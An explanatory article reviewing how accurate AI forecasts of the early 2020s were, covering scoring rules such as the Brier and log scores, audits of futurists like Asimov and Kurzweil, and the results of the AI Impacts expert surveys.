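# How accurate were the AI forecasts of the early 2020s?

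## What was forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Between 2020 and early 2023, many people attached dates and numbers to their predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers extrapolated how much computing power future models would take. Volunteers on forecasting websites competed to predict test scores, companies announced when driverless taxis would arrive, and sceptics named feats that they thought the technology of the day would never manage. Most of these predictions concern the years 2022 to 2026. As of October 2026, nearly all of those dates have passed, so we can check how accurate the predictions were and, where they failed, whether people had expected too much or too little.

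### What happened between 2020 and 2026

In May 2020 the San Francisco company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns to continue a text by training on a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, which let people chat with a later model of the same family, went online on 30 November 2022. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that it reached 100 million users in January 2023, two months after launch. OpenAI's own staff had not expected this. Willison (2025), a programmer who keeps a running record of the field, quotes John Schulman of OpenAI, who had expected the chatbot to gain a following but not to reach the mainstream. Willison also cites a Forbes account that the company had shelved the product in autumn 2022 and then reversed the decision. The staff were surprised by how many people wanted to use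 it, so a forecaster could be right about what models would be able to do and still misjudge how fast the public would adopt them.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, an early "reasoning model", which writes out its reasoning at length before answering. Through 2025 and 2026 developers built such models into agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large piece of software, with only occasional checks by a person.

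How hard a forecast was therefore depends a good deal on its date. A forecaster writing in August 2021 had seen GPT-3 but nothing like ChatGPT, while one writing in January 2023 had watched ChatGPT spread for weeks.

### Compute, size and test scores

Many of the predictions concern model size, training compute, or benchmark scores. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to score models.

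An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, shows how to calculate the compute used to train an ordinary language model. It counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) processed in training, then triples the result to include the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

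A model's size and its training compute need not rise together. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, and 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion but was trained on about four times as much text. PaLM, a Google model of 2022, took roughly eight times as much compute as GPT-3. A forecaster who foresaw that rise in compute could still be badly wrong about parameter counts.

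Several forecasting contests used the same two benchmarks. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced one of them, now usually called MMLU, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In one high-school mathematics question, the test-taker must count the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and choose from 75, 76 (the correct answer), 22 and 23. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%. The researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, though they had to guess the human figure for some of the exams the questions came from.

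The three GPT-3 models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters all scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than chance. Only the version with 175 billion parameters did better. A forecaster who extended the trend from the three smaller models would have missed the jump.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder test, MATH, the following year. It has 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the model must produce each answer without options to choose from. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different groups of two he can pick. The answer is 7, because two yellows make one group and the four colours make six pairs of different colours. Models in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. A computer science PhD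 student who did not especially like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The human scores are based on only 20 problems, which each person had an hour to solve by hand.

The MATH paper also contains a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend in scores against model size and found that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had. They concluded that large gains would need new algorithms. They also found that accuracy fell when models wrote out a solution before the answer, a technique on which reasoning models later came to rely. A careful reader in 2021 thus had two good reasons to expect slow progress. But the paper forecast only the result of scaling alone, so a high score that came from new training methods would prove that reader wrong without refuting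 the paper's claim.

### Scoring a probability

The most common score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For example, two people forecast whether a model will pass a certain exam by the end of the year, and it does. The one who said 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and the one who said 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions.

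The rule comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by hedging. (His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2; the modern version is half of it.) Statisticians call such a rule proper, meaning that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. Not every plausible rule is proper, and the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, the best-known public forecasting website, gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average under that rule, while an exaggerated 5% scores 0.80.

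A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. In a review of its own AI questions, Metaculus adds that someone who enters random probabilities should expect 0.33. But 0.25 can be too easy to beat. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time, without knowing which three they would be, would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095. AI questions seldom have a comparable historical record to provide a base rate, so graders often use 0.25 instead.

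Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 50% chance will score 0.25, while one who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will score 0.09 on average. Comparing the Brier scores of two groups who answered different questions is therefore close to worthless.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which on a yes-or-no question is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The two differ mostly in how they treat near-certainty, and a single rash forecast can ruin an average log score. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that fails to happen gets a log score of −4.6 (with natural logarithms, as on Metaculus today), and one who gives it 99.9% gets −6.9. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998.

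Forecasters also change their minds, so graders have to decide which forecast to count. Suppose someone says 20% for nine months and 90% for the next three, and then the event happens. The closing forecast has a Brier score of 0.01. Metaculus normally averages the score over the time each forecast stood, which here gives 0.48. Both methods are valid, but the average comes closer to measuring foresight, because the closing score measures how well people read the news in the final weeks.

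### Scoring a number, and testing for bias

For a question with a numerical answer, such as the best MATH score by a given date, a forecaster spreads probability over a range of values. The log score then depends on the probability density the forecaster gave the true value, relative to the density it would have if probability were spread evenly over the whole range.

Say the range runs from 0 to 100. The even spread puts 1% on each point. A forecaster who puts half of the probability evenly between 50 and 75 has 2% on each point there. If the true value is 60, the forecast had twice the uniform density at that spot, and with logarithms to base 2 the score is log₂ 2 = 1, or one bit. Had the true value been 90, in the region over which the forecaster spread the other half, the density would have been two-thirds of the uniform one and the score about −0.6 bits. Zero means no better than the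 even spread. (Some software reverses the sign, so that lower is better.)

This score depends only on the density at the true value, so it gives no credit for near misses. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) accounts for them by treating the forecast as a long series of yes-or-no questions ("Will the value be below 10? Below 11?") and averaging the Brier scores.

None of these scores shows whether a forecaster predicted too much progress or too little. A separate test measures how much of the forecaster's probability lay below the true value on each question. If the forecaster gave a 95% chance to anything under 30 points and the result was 30, the true value fell at the 95th percentile. If the forecaster was well calibrated, the true values should be spread evenly across the percentiles. With 20 questions, about four should land in the top fifth; if eleven do, the forecasts were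 too low.

| Where the true values fall in the forecasts | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Evenly from bottom to top | No sign of bias |
| Mostly near the top | Forecasts too low |
| Mostly near the bottom | Forecasts too high |
| At both ends | Ranges too narrow (overconfidence) |
| In the middle | Ranges too wide |

Graders can easily mis-score questions where a lower number means faster progress, such as those about error rates. They must reverse the direction of these results before adding them to the rest.

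An even pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) points out that forecasters with plain faults can still produce one. For example, someone who was always too low on test scores and always too high on chip prices could look unbiased once a grader pooled the two. The paper also advises against formal significance tests in most practical settings, because forecasts are often correlated. This matters for AI, where one new model or one chip shortage can settle a dozen questions in the same direction. The samples are also small. Metaculus had 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones to grade in its review. A lean is therefore worth taking seriously if it is clear and appears across many unrelated questions, but probably not if it is slight.

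A forecaster can also be calibrated but of little use, since someone who gives the same very wide range every time may still capture the right share of true values. Bosse and colleagues say forecasts should be as narrow as possible while remaining calibrated.

### Four kinds of forecast

This arithmetic requires probabilities from the forecaster. Many of the best-known predictions of the early 2020s did not include them, and it would be unfair to grade those predictions as if they did.

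A probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date is the easiest forecast to score, if the question specifies exactly what will settle it. But a single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Someone who gives each of ten events a 10% chance should expect one of them to happen, and the Brier score of 0.81 on that question is not a sign of a mistake.

A median with a range also allows the bias test, since it roughly describes a whole distribution. If a forecast gives only a median, graders can measure the size and direction of the miss, but they can't tell whether a miss of 15 points was a blunder or well within what the forecaster thought possible. When the median is a date decades away, as in many forecasts of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did), graders can't yet judge the forecast by its outcome. They can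 only check its assumptions about the years that have already passed.

Scenarios, which describe the coming years as if they had already happened, need another scoring method. A scenario combines many claims, so the whole is nearly always improbable even when each claim is likely. Five independent claims at 80% each have only a 33% chance of all coming true. One false detail therefore doesn't refute a scenario. Graders usually split the text into separate claims and mark each as right or wrong. Some also rate how hard each claim was to foresee, because safe predictions would otherwise score better than bold ones. The result depends heavily on how the grader divides the text, since a correct guess about one trend can appear in six sentences and be counted six times.

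The last kind of forecast is the loose public claim, such as "language models are a dead end". The grader must first decide what would have counted as a dead end, and usually does so after seeing the outcome, which leaves plenty of room to favour either side. Weather services have a mild version of this problem with forecasts in words. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists, lists a worded five-day outlook separately from a probability of rain, and the methods it gives for the outlook are essentially inspection by eye and sorting into categories. For a claim about AI, the fairest test comes from what the author wrote at the time, such as a list of tasks that the author said language models would fail. Sometimes the author also accepted a bet, with a deadline and a judge. A person who takes even odds on an event has in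 effect given it a probability of at least 50%, and a grader can score that like any other probability forecast.

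## Audits of earlier futurists

People were forecasting technology decades ahead long before the 2020s, mostly in loose public claims with no probability attached. Around 2020 to 2022, several writers reviewed these old forecasts to see whether such efforts deserve any trust. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, had a stake in the answer because he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose staff had spent thousands of hours on forecasts of transformative AI. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future and had warned against looking only at those who became famous for being right.

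Karnofsky asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose the three by googling science fiction's "Big Three", a phrase he vaguely remembered. Arb graded only their non-fiction, though all three were famous for their stories.

### Arb's grading of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions by hand and with pattern-matching software. Contractors helped grade the predictions, and the work took about eight weeks. Arb offered critics $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed in response to their criticism. Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally gave these the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions, so the due dates are often guesses.

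The grader first marks a prediction 0 if it is clearly wrong, 1 if it is ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it is clearly right. The grader then rates its difficulty as 1 if it was already generally known, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but on trend, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to base it on. Multiplying the two marks gives a score from 0 to 10.

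Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only uncrewed craft would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in preparation. Arb marked this right and rated its difficulty at 4 or above, so it earns at least 8 points. Asimov also expected transparent cubes showing three-dimensional television, a prediction with a difficulty of 3 that was wrong and earns nothing. Multiplying correctness by difficulty rewards bold predictions, but the size of the reward is only a convention. Someone who repeats well-known facts averages 2 points per prediction, the same as someone who gets one difficulty-5 prediction right and four wrong. A grader later applied the same rubric to a scenario about AI that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

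Karnofsky published the counts for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, leaving out the few shorter ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate at difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

The hit rates ignore the ambiguous predictions and near misses. If we count those as 1 on the scale from 0 to 2, the average correctness is 0.91 for Asimov, 0.94 for Clarke and 0.67 for Heinlein. A different selection of Arb's data, such as one that includes the shorter forecasts, can give different averages.

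Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would affect the economy or culture. Asimov got 11 of 15 clear-cut predictions about capabilities right, and 12 of 37 about effects. Clarke's rates were 51% and 40%, and Heinlein's were 41% and 19%. *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier and more informal review, also found that futurists were poor at foreseeing the social consequences of technologies and which products would sell, and that they often expected things too soon.

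The difficulty ratings are the weakest part of the exercise. If they measured how hard a prediction was to make, hit rates should fall as difficulty rises, but Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the predictions rated hard. This may be due to chance, since the samples are small, or to hindsight, since a detailed claim that came true looks prescient to a grader who knows the outcome. Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London. Arb first rated this among the hard predictions and then lowered it to 3, which Karnofsky thought was a mistake. Old-fashioned wording also makes grading harder. Leech recalls that he often smirked at a claim before realising it had come true under another name.

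### Kurzweil, graded by a crowd

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made much more specific predictions. In a 1999 book, he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, split the 2019 predictions into 105 statements and asked for volunteers to grade them. His call for graders, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, told them to judge only whether a statement was true in 2019, ignoring any effects of COVID-19 and how trivial the statement was. For example, "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true.

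Thirty-four volunteers returned 3,078 grades of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported that 12% of the grades were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five predictions, all of which they graded false. Most of the five were about virtual reality, including one that touch would be fully convincing in simulated environments. The prediction they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

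These percentages are shares of votes, although both Slashdot and Karnofsky presented them as shares of predictions. Dan Luu, an engineer who reviewed futurists' records in 2022, called the totals meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. He preferred to average the grades for each statement and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

Luu is right that a share of votes isn't a share of predictions, but skipped statements can't have distorted the result much, since 24 of the 34 volunteers graded everything and supplied over four-fifths of the votes. Averaging is also biased, because a few dissenters can pull a statement's grade towards the middle. Luu's 3% for "true" should therefore be quoted with the figure his method gives for "false", which is only 32 statements, or 30%, compared with 52% of the votes.

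Armstrong had earlier run a smaller exercise on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Its graders judged about as many predictions true as false, while volunteers from a group called Youtopia were harsher. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which compares the results, concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%, although he had claimed that 127 of his 147 predictions were correct.

| Who graded Kurzweil | What they graded | Share right |
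|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong's first graders | Predictions for 2009 | About half, including "weakly true" |
| Youtopia | Predictions for 2009 | 30%, all grades of true combined |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% of votes, half of them only "weakly true" |
| Luu, averaging those votes | The same 105 statements | 3% |
| Luu, grading alone | 59 predictions listed on Wikipedia | 7% |

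The rows cover different predictions, so differences between graders don't explain all of the spread in the results. But Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were clearly less accurate than his ten-year ones, and his misses were mostly things he expected too early.

### Luu's stricter count

Luu chose from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions himself. He couldn't properly score most of them, because their predictions were too vague or were about years still to come. Of the three with enough checkable predictions, Patrick Dixon, a business author, got 8 of 79 right, Kurzweil got 4 of 59, and the physicist Michio Kaku got about 3% in the part of his book that Luu read.

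For contrast, Luu added people he remembered as accurate. Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google, scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions he made in 2004. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extreme views. Luu also admired internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s that foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system, but they were not specific enough to score.

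Luu found that the poor predictors applied one or two big ideas, usually exponential growth, to every subject. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Dixon correctly foresaw that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that households would have lots of them.

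### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky thought Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and called the three together mediocre but far from hopeless. Luu considered that far too kind. They disagree partly because they assessed different people. Both sensibly used ready-made lists, but Karnofsky's contained novelists who wrote about the future on the side, while Luu's contained people known for their predictions, perhaps because those predictions were startling. Kurzweil is the only person both discussed, and they disagree mostly about how to grade his predictions.

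Karnofsky leaves near misses out of the calculation, while Luu counts them as misses. But counting all of Asimov's ambiguous predictions as wrong only lowers his hit rate from 44% to 35%, still far above anyone on Luu's list. Luu also marks a prediction wrong if any part of it is wrong. For example, Kurzweil predicted computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books by 2009, and Luu scored the prediction as wrong because only the book-sized computers came true.

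Vague wording is a more serious problem for Karnofsky. Arb itself noted that almost none of the predictions specified a technology, a measure it would pass and a year by which it would do so. Luu found that one passage marked as clearly right consisted of questions about how computers might change professional sport, and another claimed only that something "may well" happen. He would have left both out. We can't tell how far Asimov's rate would fall if such passages were excluded without regrading the whole list.

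There is also no agreed standard for a good score. Karnofsky admits he has no numerical benchmark and relies on his own impression of how hard the predictions were. Calling half of a series of coin flips correctly shows no skill, but a specific claim about life in fifty years can fail in many ways, and *Assessing Kurzweil* argues that getting even 30% right is much better than chance. Luu replies that we should look at which claims came true. Several of Kurzweil's successes were dull, such as his prediction that the world economy would keep growing without a global collapse, and a forecaster shouldn't get credit for boldness when only the safe predictions come true. That criticism is fair to Kurzweil and to Heinlein, who got one hard prediction right out of 17. It doesn't fit Asimov and Clarke, who together got 24 of 45 right, if Arb's difficulty ratings can be trusted.

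Muehlhauser (2017), also of Open Philanthropy, reviewed *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book of forecasts. Graders had judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser read the book as expressing 90–95% confidence, so he concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that they were overconfident but still counts the 45% accuracy as evidence of some foresight. These judgments are compatible because a forecaster can have some foresight and still badly overestimate it.

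Karnofsky argues that AI forecasts deserve more trust than Asimov's because they draw on surveys, long reports and calibration training. Luu objects that stating a probability adds nothing if the numbers behind it are guesses. His example is Open Philanthropy's 2020 biological anchors model, whose result depends heavily on an estimate of the future price of computing. The audits are of little use for judging forecasts about the next few years, because Asimov was looking fifty years ahead and most of the AI predictions that have come due looked one to five years ahead.

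### Testing Luu's findings on AI forecasts

According to Luu, accurate predictors know their field deeply and study their own past errors. He compared poor predictors from a list with good ones he recalled from memory, so this is more a hypothesis than a result. As a counterexample, he cites Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who had as much inside information as anyone but said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share.

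AI forecasts allow a better test of whether knowing a field helps people predict it, because specialists and outsiders have sometimes answered the same questions with the same deadlines. Luu notes that the successful forecasters studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock mostly worked outside their own fields and did well by studying the data closely. AI researchers should beat superforecasters on AI questions if field knowledge matters most, but they may not if careful forecasting habits matter more.

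We can test whether forecasters paid attention to past errors when the same people forecast in several rounds. If their first forecasts of test scores were too low, we can check whether they raised their later forecasts enough. Luu's warning about exponential trends is also easy to check for training compute, because forecasters wrote down growth rates.

It is harder to test whether someone was right for the right reasons. Dixon correctly predicted that software would stay full of bugs, but he thought this would happen because programmers would always be rewriting it for new chips. This test is possible only for forecasters who published their reasoning, and many contest entrants gave only numbers.

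### The selection problem

If 1,000 people with no skill each make ten guesses, each with a 50% chance of being right, about eleven people will get nine or more right. Those eleven will appear highly skilled if they become famous and someone later audits the same ten guesses.

Fame influences whose predictions people think of grading. When *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see?* asked for candidates for an audit like Arb's, one reply named Napoleon, Einstein and John von Neumann, among others. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's. Famous cases are reasonable for trying out methods of analysis, but they can't show how accurate AI predictions usually are. Choosing them can make forecasters look more accurate than is typical, or less accurate, since some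 forecasters are famous for spectacular mistakes.

One remedy is to choose people for something unrelated to their accuracy, as Karnofsky did with the novelists. Another is to grade only the predictions that a person made after becoming known for being right. Luu defends his choice of Yegge partly by saying that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. Surveys and contests largely avoid the problem, because the organisers record everyone's answers before anyone knows who will be right. An audit of a 2016 survey of AI researchers therefore has an advantage that an audit of a single AI scenario usually lacks, especially if people started grading the scenario because it already looked accurate.

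## Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones. These included folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and playing poker well enough to win the World Series. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions, so we can compare what researchers expected before and after ChatGPT's release.

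### Grading the 2016 forecasts

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) graded the 32 milestones as they stood in February 2023. Respondents had estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't check what a laboratory could have done, so Levermore counted only public achievements. To allow for the year a laboratory might need, he compared achievements 6.5 years after the survey with the forecast probabilities for 5.5 years.

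He estimated that the respondents had expected AI to reach about nine milestones by then, and he judged that it had reached ten. Some of his judgments were subjective, so he gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number reached.

Levermore first gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, then corrected it to 0.21. After readers challenged him, he changed StarCraft from met to unmet and "explain a computer's moves in a game" from unmet to met, which left the number of milestones met at ten. Only the second change affected the score. He had rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents were asked about, which made StarCraft a 50% forecast, and a 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the milestone is met. The explanation milestone had a 10% forecast, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which raised the average over 32 milestones from 0.1875 to 0.2125. Reversing his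 judgment on the history essay as well would have raised the average to 0.24.

Levermore then tested whether the respondents had expected progress to be too fast or too slow. He multiplied all their forecast times by 1.5, so that a 50% chance after 10 years became a 50% chance after 15, and the score worsened to 0.26. Dividing the times by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Even a factor of 1.2 made the forecasts worse in both directions, so the respondents had the overall pace about right.

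The respondents were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. AI reached six milestones that they had given only a 10% chance, and five of those involved language or code. It had not reached four that they had given at least a 50% chance: three video-game tasks and laundry. These errors cancelled out in the total. Someone who knew in hindsight that 31% of the milestones would be reached, and gave each one that chance, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones once and got 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the respondents had some idea of the order, but not much.

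### How AI Impacts calculates a median year

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 these conferences were NeurIPS and ICML, the main machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added three more conferences and a journal. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. Each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks then on the list, which gave about 250 forecasts per task.

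Half the respondents name the years by which a task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give its probability at three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The organisers fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that set its shape and spread. They then average everyone's curves and find the pooled median, the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three people give a task a 90%, 50% and 10% chance by 2040, for example, the pooled median is 2040.

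Respondents gave different forecasts when asked how long an event would take to reach a given probability than when asked for its probability by a given year, although the answers should agree. In 2016 the typical respondent to the first version said the chance of a computer-written Top 40 song would reach 50% in ten years. When the question asked for the probability at ten years, the typical answer was 27.5%. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

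### The 2022 survey

The last survey before ChatGPT ran from June to August 2022. Almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared both sets of forecasts with events up to early 2023. The table shows eight of the milestones he counted as met. His medians, like Levermore's, are the middle answers to the question about years and don't come from the fitted curves.

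| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Arguably met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects in images into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
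| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain a computer's moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

The ninth was sorting lists of numbers much longer than any seen in training, which respondents expected in 2027 and Alexander dated to 2022.

All nine were met before their 2022 median dates, but no milestone had a 2022 median earlier than 2024, so none could have been late by early 2023. The probabilities are better evidence. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being met so soon. If all 32 milestones had had a 10% chance, we would expect about three to be met by then. Alexander's grading isn't entirely consistent, since he counts speech transcription and building a 3D model from video as met when he grades the 2016 survey but not the 2022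 one. Counting them for 2022 would make that survey's forecasts look even slower.

### Milestones that AI had already reached

Three of the milestones in the table had arguably been reached before the 2022 survey began. Grace kept them so that the list would match the one from 2016. A program called Pluribus had beaten professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, at Texas hold 'em in 2019, and Alexander and the two other judges agreed that this met the poker milestone.

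The Python milestone is more doubtful. The question describes a system that is given only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard method. OpenAI's Codex could write a quicksort program in 2021, but it had trained on public code that contained many versions of quicksort. That violates the restriction if it covers training data, but the restriction may cover only what a user provides when setting the task. The second reading seems better, because another milestone is to win at StarCraft "given a video of the screen", which can hardly mean that the system never trained on anything else.

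Respondents may also have assumed that nobody would ask about a task AI could already do, and so read the questions as harder than they were. Alexander responds by looking at the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which respondents had put four to ten years away. These weren't trick questions, although the correct answer was still zero years under the survey's definition of "feasible", since a laboratory could evidently do the tasks in under a year.

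Respondents seem to have relied on round numbers. Of the 32 medians in 2022, 16 were exactly five years ahead and six were exactly ten. In 2016, 15 were exactly ten years ahead. Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the year. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical median moved three years later, half the six-year shift that would have occurred if respondents had kept choosing the same number of years. Relying on round numbers did little harm to the 2016 forecasts, because many of the tasks were five to ten years away.

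The habit can't explain everything, because respondents moved some distant milestones much closer. The median forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition moved from 2051 to 2027, and the median for proving new theorems worthy of a top journal moved from 2066 to 2037. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so this was not a case of the same people failing to learn from their mistakes.

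### When machines will do everything better

The most quoted results are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar question is about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it.

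| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, then moved it by a year after small changes to its code and data cleaning. The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts published those results only in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. It analysed 1,580 responses. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

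The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey's wider sample doesn't explain the shift, because Grace and colleagues found that NeurIPS and ICML authors held much the same views as the other respondents. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in those months is the obvious explanation. Even so, the forecasts for the 32 milestones included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

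A 2019 survey shows that researchers hardly expected this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that among people who had also answered in 2016, the pooled date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. New respondents gave 2060, but for a looser definition that covered almost all economically relevant tasks, so their date doesn't belong in the table.

We can't yet check the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) against outcomes. In 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so its absence by then is almost no evidence about the forecast's accuracy. But the revisions since 2022 have all been towards earlier dates, in line with the short-term milestones, which arrived sooner than forecast.

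### Tasks and occupations

A machine that can do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. Yet in every survey, respondents predicted that machines would be able to do all occupations at least 56 years after they could do all tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they point to several differences between the questions. The question about tasks (HLMI) tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, while the question about occupations doesn't. Before answering about all occupations, respondents estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and name a job likely to be among the last automated. In 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the category closest to their own. Thinking about particular hard jobs may lead them to give later dates. They may also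 have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

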